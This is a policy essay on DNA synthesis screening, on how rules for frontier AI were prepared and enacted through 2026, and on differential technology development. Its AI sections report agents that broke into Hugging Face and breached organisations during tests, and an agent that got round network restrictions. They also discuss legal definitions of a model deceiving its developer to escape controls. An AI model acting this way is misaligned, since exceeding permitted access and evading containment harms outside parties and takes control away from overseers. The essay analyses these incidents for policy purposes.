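Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, a DNA company executive, explains that if a sequence raises concern, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

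### Why check DNA orders

Sentinel's staff and their research partners assessed more than 200 places to intervene besides DNA synthesis, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. Unlike an order for pipettes, an order for DNA also shows what the customer wants to make. Few companies can make accurate, gene-length DNA. The researchers count about 200 worldwide, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

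Most of these advantages already existed in the early 2000s, when synthesis was so expensive that few people could have misused it. It was a good time to start screening, because there were few companies to persuade and customers were not yet used to buying DNA without being asked questions.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) mentions two events that prompted action: scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and in 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. Companies and officials were responding to demonstrations, since there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

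### From poliovirus to a federal rule

| Date | Years after poliovirus | Step | Who prepared it | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | About 3 | First screening software | Private developers | Nobody |
| 2009 | 7 | International Gene Synthesis Consortium | DNA companies | Members, by agreement |
| 2010 | 8 | First US guidance | Federal officials | Nobody |
| 2023 | 21 | Revised US guidance | Federal officials | Nobody |
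| 2024 | 22 | Screening becomes a condition of federal research funding | The White House | Federally funded researchers, from 2025 |
| November 2026 | 24 | A replacement with verification and penalties | The White House | Federally funded researchers, fully from October 2027 |
| Not yet passed | At least 25 | A law covering the whole market | Members of Congress | All companies selling to American customers |

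The consortium's members paid for their own checks. The revised guidance recommended that companies verify everyone who receives a worrying sequence and that all parties keep records of transfers, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a US health department page.

Non-profits worked to make screening cheaper. In 2020, NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* proposed a shared international system that new companies could afford. NTI later set up IBBIS, which offers a free, open-source screening tool that companies can run themselves. SecureDNA offers another free tool. Philanthropists paid for much of this work and helped start the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. The consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk and now gets part of its income from member companies. The International Organization for Standardization included screening in a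 gene-synthesis standard in 2024.

The technical preparation took only a few years, but the first binding condition came 14 years after the first guidance. Without an attack, officials were under little pressure to impose costs on a useful industry. They moved quickly once President Joe Biden ordered a framework in October 2023, and the White House published it on 29 April 2024. According to the legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the framework incorporated parts of the 2023 guidance. This supports the earlier advice to have a draft ready, though it can be a long time before a leader takes it up.

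Screening under the 2024 framework was due to start in April 2025 with sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, and extend to those of 50 or more on 13 October 2026. But on 5 May 2025 Donald Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they took 18 months. On 2 October 2026, Ram was still warning in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that companies were about to face the second stage without the guidance officials had promised. An executive order can put a rule in place sooner, but the next president can reopen it just as easily.

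### What the new American policy covers

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

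Verification is the biggest improvement. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers only had to declare that they screened, and later tests found that some suppliers screened badly. Several of these tests remain unpublished, for good security reasons, so outsiders can't judge how common the failures were. Mackelprang (2025) had recommended independent assessments by January 2026 in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*. NIST will now test both software and suppliers, but Wang's Chinese article *US Issues New Rules on Synthetic DNA* (2026) reports that NIST has not received enough money to do so. Drew Endy of Stanford, who considers the policy real progress, told *Science* that NIST would have to do a great deal in a short time.

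The policy doesn't apply to privately funded buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding. This share doesn't measure how much risk the policy removes, because an attacker doesn't need federal funding. The policy's effect depends largely on whether suppliers that have to screen some customers will screen them all. Kevin Esvelt hopes they will, but NTI points out that they aren't required to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

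Congress could close this gap with the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026 with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says the bill would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA companies screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill would cover every provider selling to American customers and require audits.

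The bill has unusually broad support. DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from June. But in mid-November neither S. 3741 nor a House bill, H.R. 10197, had passed, and both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts first. NTI wants legislators to combine the two bills and pass them early in the next Congress, with binding rules within a year. Even on that schedule, a rule for the whole American market would come about 26 years after the poliovirus experiment.

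### How much coverage is enough

Sentinel's staff want more than 80% of DNA synthesis providers to screen by 2030. They argue that even if some providers don't screen, screening by the others can still deter people who would misuse synthetic DNA and help the police catch them.

A simplified version of their model shows when this is true. Let c be the share of companies that screen and e the chance that a company that screens catches a dangerous order. After a refusal, there is a probability r that the police arrest the buyer or the buyer gives up. Otherwise, the buyer tries again with a company chosen at random. The chance that the buyer eventually gets the material is:

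P = (1 − ce) ÷ (1 − ce(1 − r))

Suppose e is 90% and r is 50%.

| Companies that screen | Chance the buyer succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Increasing screening coverage helps more when coverage is already high. Raising it from 10% to 20% cuts the buyer's chance of success by five percentage points, while raising it from 70% to 80% cuts it by ten. Sentinel's fuller model shows a similar pattern, with little benefit until coverage passes 50–60%. A voluntary scheme that slowly adds companies could therefore run for years without making anyone much safer.

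Refusals also need to have consequences for the buyer. If r falls to 10% at 80% coverage, the buyer's chance of success rises from 44% to 80%, and if r is zero, a buyer who keeps trying always succeeds eventually. Reporting flagged orders to the FBI, which the new policy requires, may therefore matter as much as the screening software.

The calculation assumes that buyers can't tell which companies screen, so Sentinel's staff oppose public lists of those that do. They compare screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, though fewer than 2% of cars had one. But car thieves risk being caught with every theft, while a terrorist may need to succeed only once, which weakens the comparison. It's also hard to keep the names secret when federally funded researchers need to know which suppliers are certified.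 A screening law that covered every supplier would avoid this problem.

### Who pays

Checking sequences is cheap because free software can do it. Checking customers costs more because staff have to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. A study that IFP cites put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70–210, so a human check could add 7–20% to a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted one less than 2%. The cost would fall further if researchers could prove their identity once and use the result with every supplier.

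Under a voluntary system, companies that screen bear these costs and sometimes turn away sales, but everyone benefits. Gammack complains that a competitor that skips screening may win the order. This explains why an industry would ask for regulation. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to suit themselves. For example, large firms might support paperwork that small rivals can't afford, though free tools make this less likely.

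A British cost-benefit analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that compulsory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, for a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. That implies costs of about £60 million a year. The benefits are much less certain than the costs because they depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one. But screening would break even if the benefits were less than a third as large as estimated.

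### Keeping the list up to date

The 2024 framework's first stage used two existing American lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. Such lists are simple to enforce, but naming an organism doesn't tell a company which parts of its DNA are dangerous. Many genes in a deadly bacterium also occur in harmless relatives. Flagging all of these genes delays legitimate researchers, but standards differ if each company makes its own exceptions. The new policy makes NIST responsible for the list of worrying sequences and the method for identifying them. NIST can update these faster than Congress can amend a law, if it has enough staff.

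AI can now design DNA sequences that don't resemble any on a list of known dangerous ones but might still be dangerous, so researchers are developing software that also predicts what a sequence would do. Teran notes that analysts have criticised S. 3741 for relying on resemblance. Adding function-based screening is sensible, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong, and companies can't apply a vague legal standard consistently. Sentinel's staff consider it more urgent to get more companies to screen, since better software only helps at companies that use it.

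Regulators also have to choose the minimum length of sequence to screen. Shorter sequences contain less information, so dangerous ones are harder to tell from harmless ones. Up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make whole genes, which also makes it harder to cover them all. But Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that screening only genes is no longer safe because assembly techniques have improved. The drop in the minimum from 200 nucleotides to 50 therefore seems justified. Some groups have begun work on a clearinghouse where companies could compare suspicious orders.

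### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. The American guidance already recommended that manufacturers build in screening and check their customers, and the 2024 framework covered sales of the machines. Under the new policy, a machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

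Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that this applies only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but doesn't require it. Few laboratories have the machines so far, and most of the machines can't yet make long sequences, so regulators still have time to act at low cost. That time shrinks each year, because manufacturers can build a check into a new model far more easily than they can change thousands of machines already in use. Yet in November 2026, Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody working full-time on the problem, a gap that a funder could fill by paying one salary.

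### Beyond the United States

The United States, China and the EU together have about 70% of gene-length providers. Even perfect compliance in all three would not reach Sentinel's 80% target without help from companies or governments elsewhere. If only the United States and the EU acted, laws would cover 36%.

As of June 2026, no government had put a general screening mandate into effect. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2025) called for a law requiring British buyers to use companies that screen, and the government has since named compulsory screening as a priority. The European Commission included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, which is otherwise meant mainly to loosen regulation. New Zealand has also introduced legislation.

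Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers of all kinds have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Many of the others are in poorer countries whose governments haven't considered screening, which is easier to change than active opposition.

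American purchasing power can encourage foreign companies to improve their screening. Sentinel's staff spoke to at least one German company that did so because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But the US has little such leverage over companies that sell mainly within China. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* suggests putting screening on the agenda of the two countries' AI talks, since it places little burden on AI developers and neither government has a strong reason to object. Some leading Chinese companies already screen voluntarily, so negotiators could build on existing practice.

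### When the danger isn't in the sequence

Even perfect sequence screening would miss some future dangers. A mirror bacterium could have the same DNA sequence as a harmless natural one and still be dangerous, because the danger would come from the handedness of its molecules.

Tucholski (2026) discusses a broader version of this problem in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*. Synthetic cells range from bundles of molecules that can't reproduce to entities with their own genomes, so rules that apply to a named organism or sequence may miss a risky cell or burden a harmless one. Drawing on a National Academies report, Tucholski recommends basing oversight on a system's properties, its purpose and where it will be used. For instance, a cell that can reproduce outside the laboratory would deserve more scrutiny than one that stops working within hours, whatever DNA each contains.

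A property-based rule would be harder to apply than a list. Software can compare a sequence with a list in seconds, but a person has to judge whether a new kind of cell could survive in soil, and reviewers may disagree. DNA suppliers rarely know enough about a project to decide. Funders and laboratory safety committees are better placed, because they see the research plan and can ask questions before the work starts. They should review the project again when its design changes, since a cell that can't reproduce in the first design may be able to in a later one.

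## How to prepare rules for AI

The people who began preparing rules for advanced AI in 2015 were worried about systems that nobody had built yet, so they had no equivalent of the list of known pathogens that a company can use to screen DNA orders. They spent the next eight years mostly on principles, research and training. Most of the rules that now cover the most powerful models were drafted after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

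### Preparing before the systems existed

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss the long-term effects of their work. Many of them signed an open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund some of it. In January 2017 the institute organised a second meeting at Asilomar, where biologists who knew which experiments they wanted to restrict had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The AI researchers produced 23 principles, including one that systems designed to improve themselves should face "strict safety and control measures", but the principles were so broad that a company could endorse them all without changing anything it did.

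Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the subject more structure in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), which proposed studying what AI might be able to do, how governments and companies would compete over it, and what good institutions for it would look like. In a related paper, Nick Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn asked how policy should change if machines might one day far surpass people. They looked for directions in which many different governments would have reason to move, such as sharing the benefits more widely, rather than trying to design an ideal policy. Conclusions this general can still hold if the technology develops in unexpected ways, but they are not specific enough to enact as law.

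Open Philanthropy also paid to train people. It helped found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 and later funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

Meanwhile, researchers worked on two measurements that a rule could use. One was the computing power that goes into training a model:

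operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

One measurement used in rules for AI is the computing power needed to train a model, which a developer can calculate before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. For example, 25,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. The other measurement is the evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a weapon. Evaluations measure the danger more directly, but they need a finished or partly trained model and a good test. Legislators have mostly used computing power to decide which companies a law covers, while companies have used evaluations to decide when a model needs more safeguards.

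### How the ideas became rules

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These frameworks are trigger rules. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous capability, the company promises to have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or, at higher capability levels, develops it further. Britain set up an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test models before release, and the United States soon did the same. Both institutes relied on developers agreeing to take part.

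Binding rules took longer. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. In October 2023, President Biden ordered US developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold.

| Instrument | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum penalty | In force |
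|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Dangerous capabilities that the company defines | Add safeguards before release or further development | None of their own | From September 2023 |
| AI safety institutes | Developer's agreement | Institute tests models and advises | None | From November 2023 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Document the model; for systemic risk, also test it, reduce risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
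| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, shutdown mechanism, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | For the most serious violations, 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Never (vetoed September 2024) |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
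| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Similar, but report within 72 hours and register with the state | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds independent audits of whether companies comply, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

California enacted SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047. That bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's official analysis of SB 53, *SB 53* (2025). *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade group CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom then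 asked a group of experts for advice. They published their final report in June 2025, and by July Senator Scott Wiener had rewritten SB 53 to include many of its recommendations, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company defines dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects it from theft, and manages risks from using it internally. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It also lets California punish a company for breaking its own commitments, but it doesn't require those commitments to be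 strong or specify how low a risk must be before a company may release a model.

New York's law changed more between passage and enforcement. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and was to take effect 90 days after signature (*Guide to the RAISE Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so it would have taken effect in March 2026. But she had negotiated a replacement, which she signed on 27 March (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, cuts the fines by 90% and relies on disclosure instead of a ban on risky releases. Its definition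 of catastrophic risk, almost word for word California's, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The size of the fines matters because paying them may be cheaper than complying. Suppose a company has $20 billion in annual revenue and spends $1 billion on computation to train a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would each allow a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, or about 26 minutes of revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed $100 million for a serious one, and the EU can impose up to $600 million. Bad publicity may worry a company more than the state fines do, but only if journalists or officials notice that it broke a promise.

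### The rules meet 2026

Company frameworks were easier to change than laws. Anthropic had originally promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 a new version of its policy removed that unconditional pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This exception removes much of the pledge's value, because competitors were always likely to be close behind when the pledge became hard to keep. There is still a reasonable argument for the exception, since a lone pause could let less careful companies take the lead. SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change, because it lets a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

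OpenAI's framework, by contrast, did lead to restrictions. It defined a "Critical" level of cyber capability, covering models that can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September 2026, years after defining this level, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach it, and said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. But OpenAI had set the threshold, tested the model and chosen the safeguards itself, and it began releasing a restricted version two days later.

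The pauses of 2026 were more improvised. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. When another OpenAI agent got round network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. These were real sacrifices, but the companies seem to have decided what to pause, and for how long, in response to each incident.

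SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, yet it isn't clear that the attack counted as a "critical safety incident". Three of the law's four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that break out of a hacking test fit that description. New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour reporting deadline wouldn't help if a company concluded that it had nothing to report. Drafters could fix this by making companies report near misses, such as an agent gaining access to an outside system without permission.

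The White House responded to the growing alarm with a one-page accord, which Trump and executives from six technology companies signed on 29 September. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of following up. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

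According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials met the companies that had signed the accord on 3 December. They agreed that the companies would hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet these deadlines, the accord could produce outside audits faster than a new law would. But nobody has agreed on what the auditors must test, and a company can withdraw at any time.

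### What the prepared rules missed

By late 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, the most urgent question was whether AI systems would soon do most of the work of building their successors. The Asilomar participants had agreed in 2017 that self-improving systems needed strict controls, but CSET found that the transparency laws enacted so far don't focus on signs that companies are automating AI research. A company could therefore fully comply with SB 53 while officials learned very little about how much of its research it had automated.

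The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* objects that "pacing" could mean many different policies. It instead proposes a trigger rule, under which the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff into new applications of AI, or into work on safety and society's defences.

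This proposal avoids slowing research before there is evidence of danger, and it gives companies something profitable to do with their chips. But if research speeds up as much as some forecasters expect, a company could pass several thresholds before officials had confirmed that it passed the first.

Congress may now act on this through the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would cover developers above the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes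 further changes under discussion, including disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and Trump would still have to sign the bill.

The administration has opposed even modest state rules. In February 2026 it told Utah legislators that a Republican's bill to require safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

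### How much influence did the early preparation have?

The public record suggests that longtermism has had less influence on AI policy than its supporters or critics may claim. Both have reasons to exaggerate, since supporters want to show donors that their money achieved something and critics want to show that a small group has captured the debate.

The best evidence comes from particular texts. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold. Anderljung was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute. Biden's order used the same figure three months after the paper, and SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act later used it too. The order's drafters may have reached the number independently, since it was a round figure a little above what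 the largest models of the time had used. But the paper shows that people in this community had a usable proposal ready when officials needed one.

The California Senate Rules Committee also lists two AI safety campaign groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, among SB 53's three co-sponsors. The bill's supporters included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the AI Futures Project, alongside the California Democratic Party, trade unions and the University of California. This is good evidence that the safety groups helped the bill advance, but not that it would have failed without them.

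The evidence from the expert report is weaker. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Reuel, Spence and colleagues (2025) thank Anderljung, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the policy researcher Miles Brundage for reviewing a draft, but reviewers can have a large effect or none. Comparing the March draft with the June report and asking the reviewers for their comments could show more about their influence. The report's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, were prominent figures with their own views, and Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

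Claims that funded staff changed policy are even harder to test. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The funder therefore had access, and the fellows probably affected which briefings legislators read, but nobody has shown that a particular rule or vote would have been different without them. The Future of Life Institute had also campaigned for EU rules to cover general-purpose models, but ChatGPT's release during the negotiations would have put those models on the agenda anyway.

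The community also lost some important arguments. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which several safety groups had backed, and Hochul's amendments removed the ban on risky releases from the RAISE Act. Early preparation seems to have influenced which models the laws cover more than how strictly the laws regulate them.

### The critics' case

Some critics object to the source of the money. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder and early investor in Anthropic. A few donors can make officials much more aware of one set of worries than of others that may deserve as much attention. Defenders reply that offices choose their fellows and that elected legislators still make the decisions. This is only a partial answer, because an office with few technical staff may depend heavily on its one specialist. Fellows and think tanks should disclose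 their funding, and other donors could pay for specialists with different priorities.

Others fear regulatory capture. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The worry is reasonable in general, but SB 53 is a poor example. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. The law is therefore unlikely to shield them from competition, but this also suggests that it requires little of them.

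The industry complains that companies face different rules in each state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, argued in December that this is especially hard on smaller businesses. That may be true of rules on chatbots or age checks, but small businesses don't train models with 10^26 operations. The largest developers can easily meet New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere.

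A third group of critics, including many who study discrimination and surveillance, say that attention to hypothetical catastrophes distracts legislators from people AI already harms. New York's record suggests that a state can address both. It began enforcing a law on AI companions in 2025, and in October 2026 Hochul signed another to protect children from manipulative chatbots. But laws on present harms don't always last either. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a version that instead requires companies to notify people. The privacy group EPIC says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Legislators' time is limited, so the critics may be right that work on frontier models displaced some other work, though nobody has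 measured how much.

Finally, the rules may target the wrong systems. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the largest ones. A biological design tool, for instance, may need far less computation than a chatbot. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Critics have also doubted that large models would do what the laws are meant to prevent. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* mocked California and New York for worrying about a "semi-sentient" model escaping its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack has made that worry much harder to mock, because the agents got out of their test without needing to be sentient.

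### What a drafter can learn

A threshold based on computing power gets out of date as developers learn to do more with less. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once needed 10^26 operations with:

10^26 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

This is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because they let more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer unusual. The American laws count computation that a developer adds after the first training run, which closes one loophole, but a company can also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. Under the revenue test, a laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell would escape most of the duties, however powerful its models were.

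Somebody therefore needs the authority to update the definitions. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. SB 53's sponsors described a version that would have let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer by regulation, as long as the definition covered only well-resourced companies at the frontier. This would have been quicker, and the limit would have protected small companies from an overzealous official. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a new law.

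Choosing between broad powers and detailed duties is harder. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that specified safety tests in 2023 would have been obsolete by 2026. But transparency alone gives officials no power to act if a company announces that it will release a dangerous model. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to be able to halt such releases.

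The best compromise is probably for the law to set a short list of lasting duties, such as publishing a framework, reporting incidents and allowing audits, and for an agency to write the technical details. The agency could also suspend a release for a limited time, with a quick appeal to a court. New York has adopted parts of this approach. Its new office can write regulations and charges large developers for its costs, so it depends less on the yearly budget. The state also opened its registration portal in November, weeks before the law takes effect (Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026)). But the office has no general power to stop a dangerous model, and giving it that power after an accident would take another vote.

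Having a text ready helps most when the public suddenly starts paying attention. SB 1047 failed, but its drafters had worked through problems such as which developers to cover and how to protect whistleblowers, and Wiener could adapt their work within weeks of the experts' report. New York then borrowed California's definitions. The White House had no comparable text in September 2026, and its signatories were still setting basic deadlines two months later.

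Draft rules written before an incident may not cover what went wrong. Legislators who return to the FRONTIER Act in January should test its wording against the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have concluded that they had nothing to report, legislators should add a sentence to the definition of a reportable incident to cover such cases.

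## How to choose which protective technologies to accelerate

Protective technologies can help when screening and laws aren't enough. For example, DNA screening can't stop someone who makes a virus without ordering DNA, and a law requiring companies to report an escaped AI agent won't bring it back. But funders can't afford to support every protective technology, and some inventions that look protective also help attackers. Funders can use differential technology development to choose among them, by asking which technologies should arrive before others.

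### From Bostrom to Sandbrink

Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because many independent powers could develop it and any ban would have gaps. A ban with gaps might be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with machines that copy themselves in the wild. He thought people could still affect how fast each technology developed, and perhaps the order. In biology, he wanted to speed up vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

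In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) finds this too dismissive of bans. He points out that the locks on his house are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar.

Bostrom's argument assumes that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. He later named this assumption the "technology completion conjecture". If so, nobody can avoid a dangerous technology forever, but the order in which technologies arrive still matters. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he explored how the risks depend on whether advanced AI comes before or after other technologies.

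In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to begin crossing oceans before they invented vaccines. He thinks inventing vaccines first would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. This assumes that the colonisers would have shared their vaccines.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns Bostrom's idea into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. It distinguishes three kinds of protective technology.

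| Kind | How it lowers the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Code locks on nuclear weapons; carbon capture at power stations |
| Defensive | Protects people without changing the dangerous technology | Vaccines against an engineered virus |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power instead of coal; replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals |

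The boundaries between safety, defensive and substitute technologies aren't sharp. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive, although manufacturers build them into the car. The distinction still helps a funder work out whom to persuade. A safety technology helps only if developers of the dangerous technology adopt it, while people can often adopt a defensive one without the developers' help. A substitute helps only if the dangerous technology's customers switch to it.

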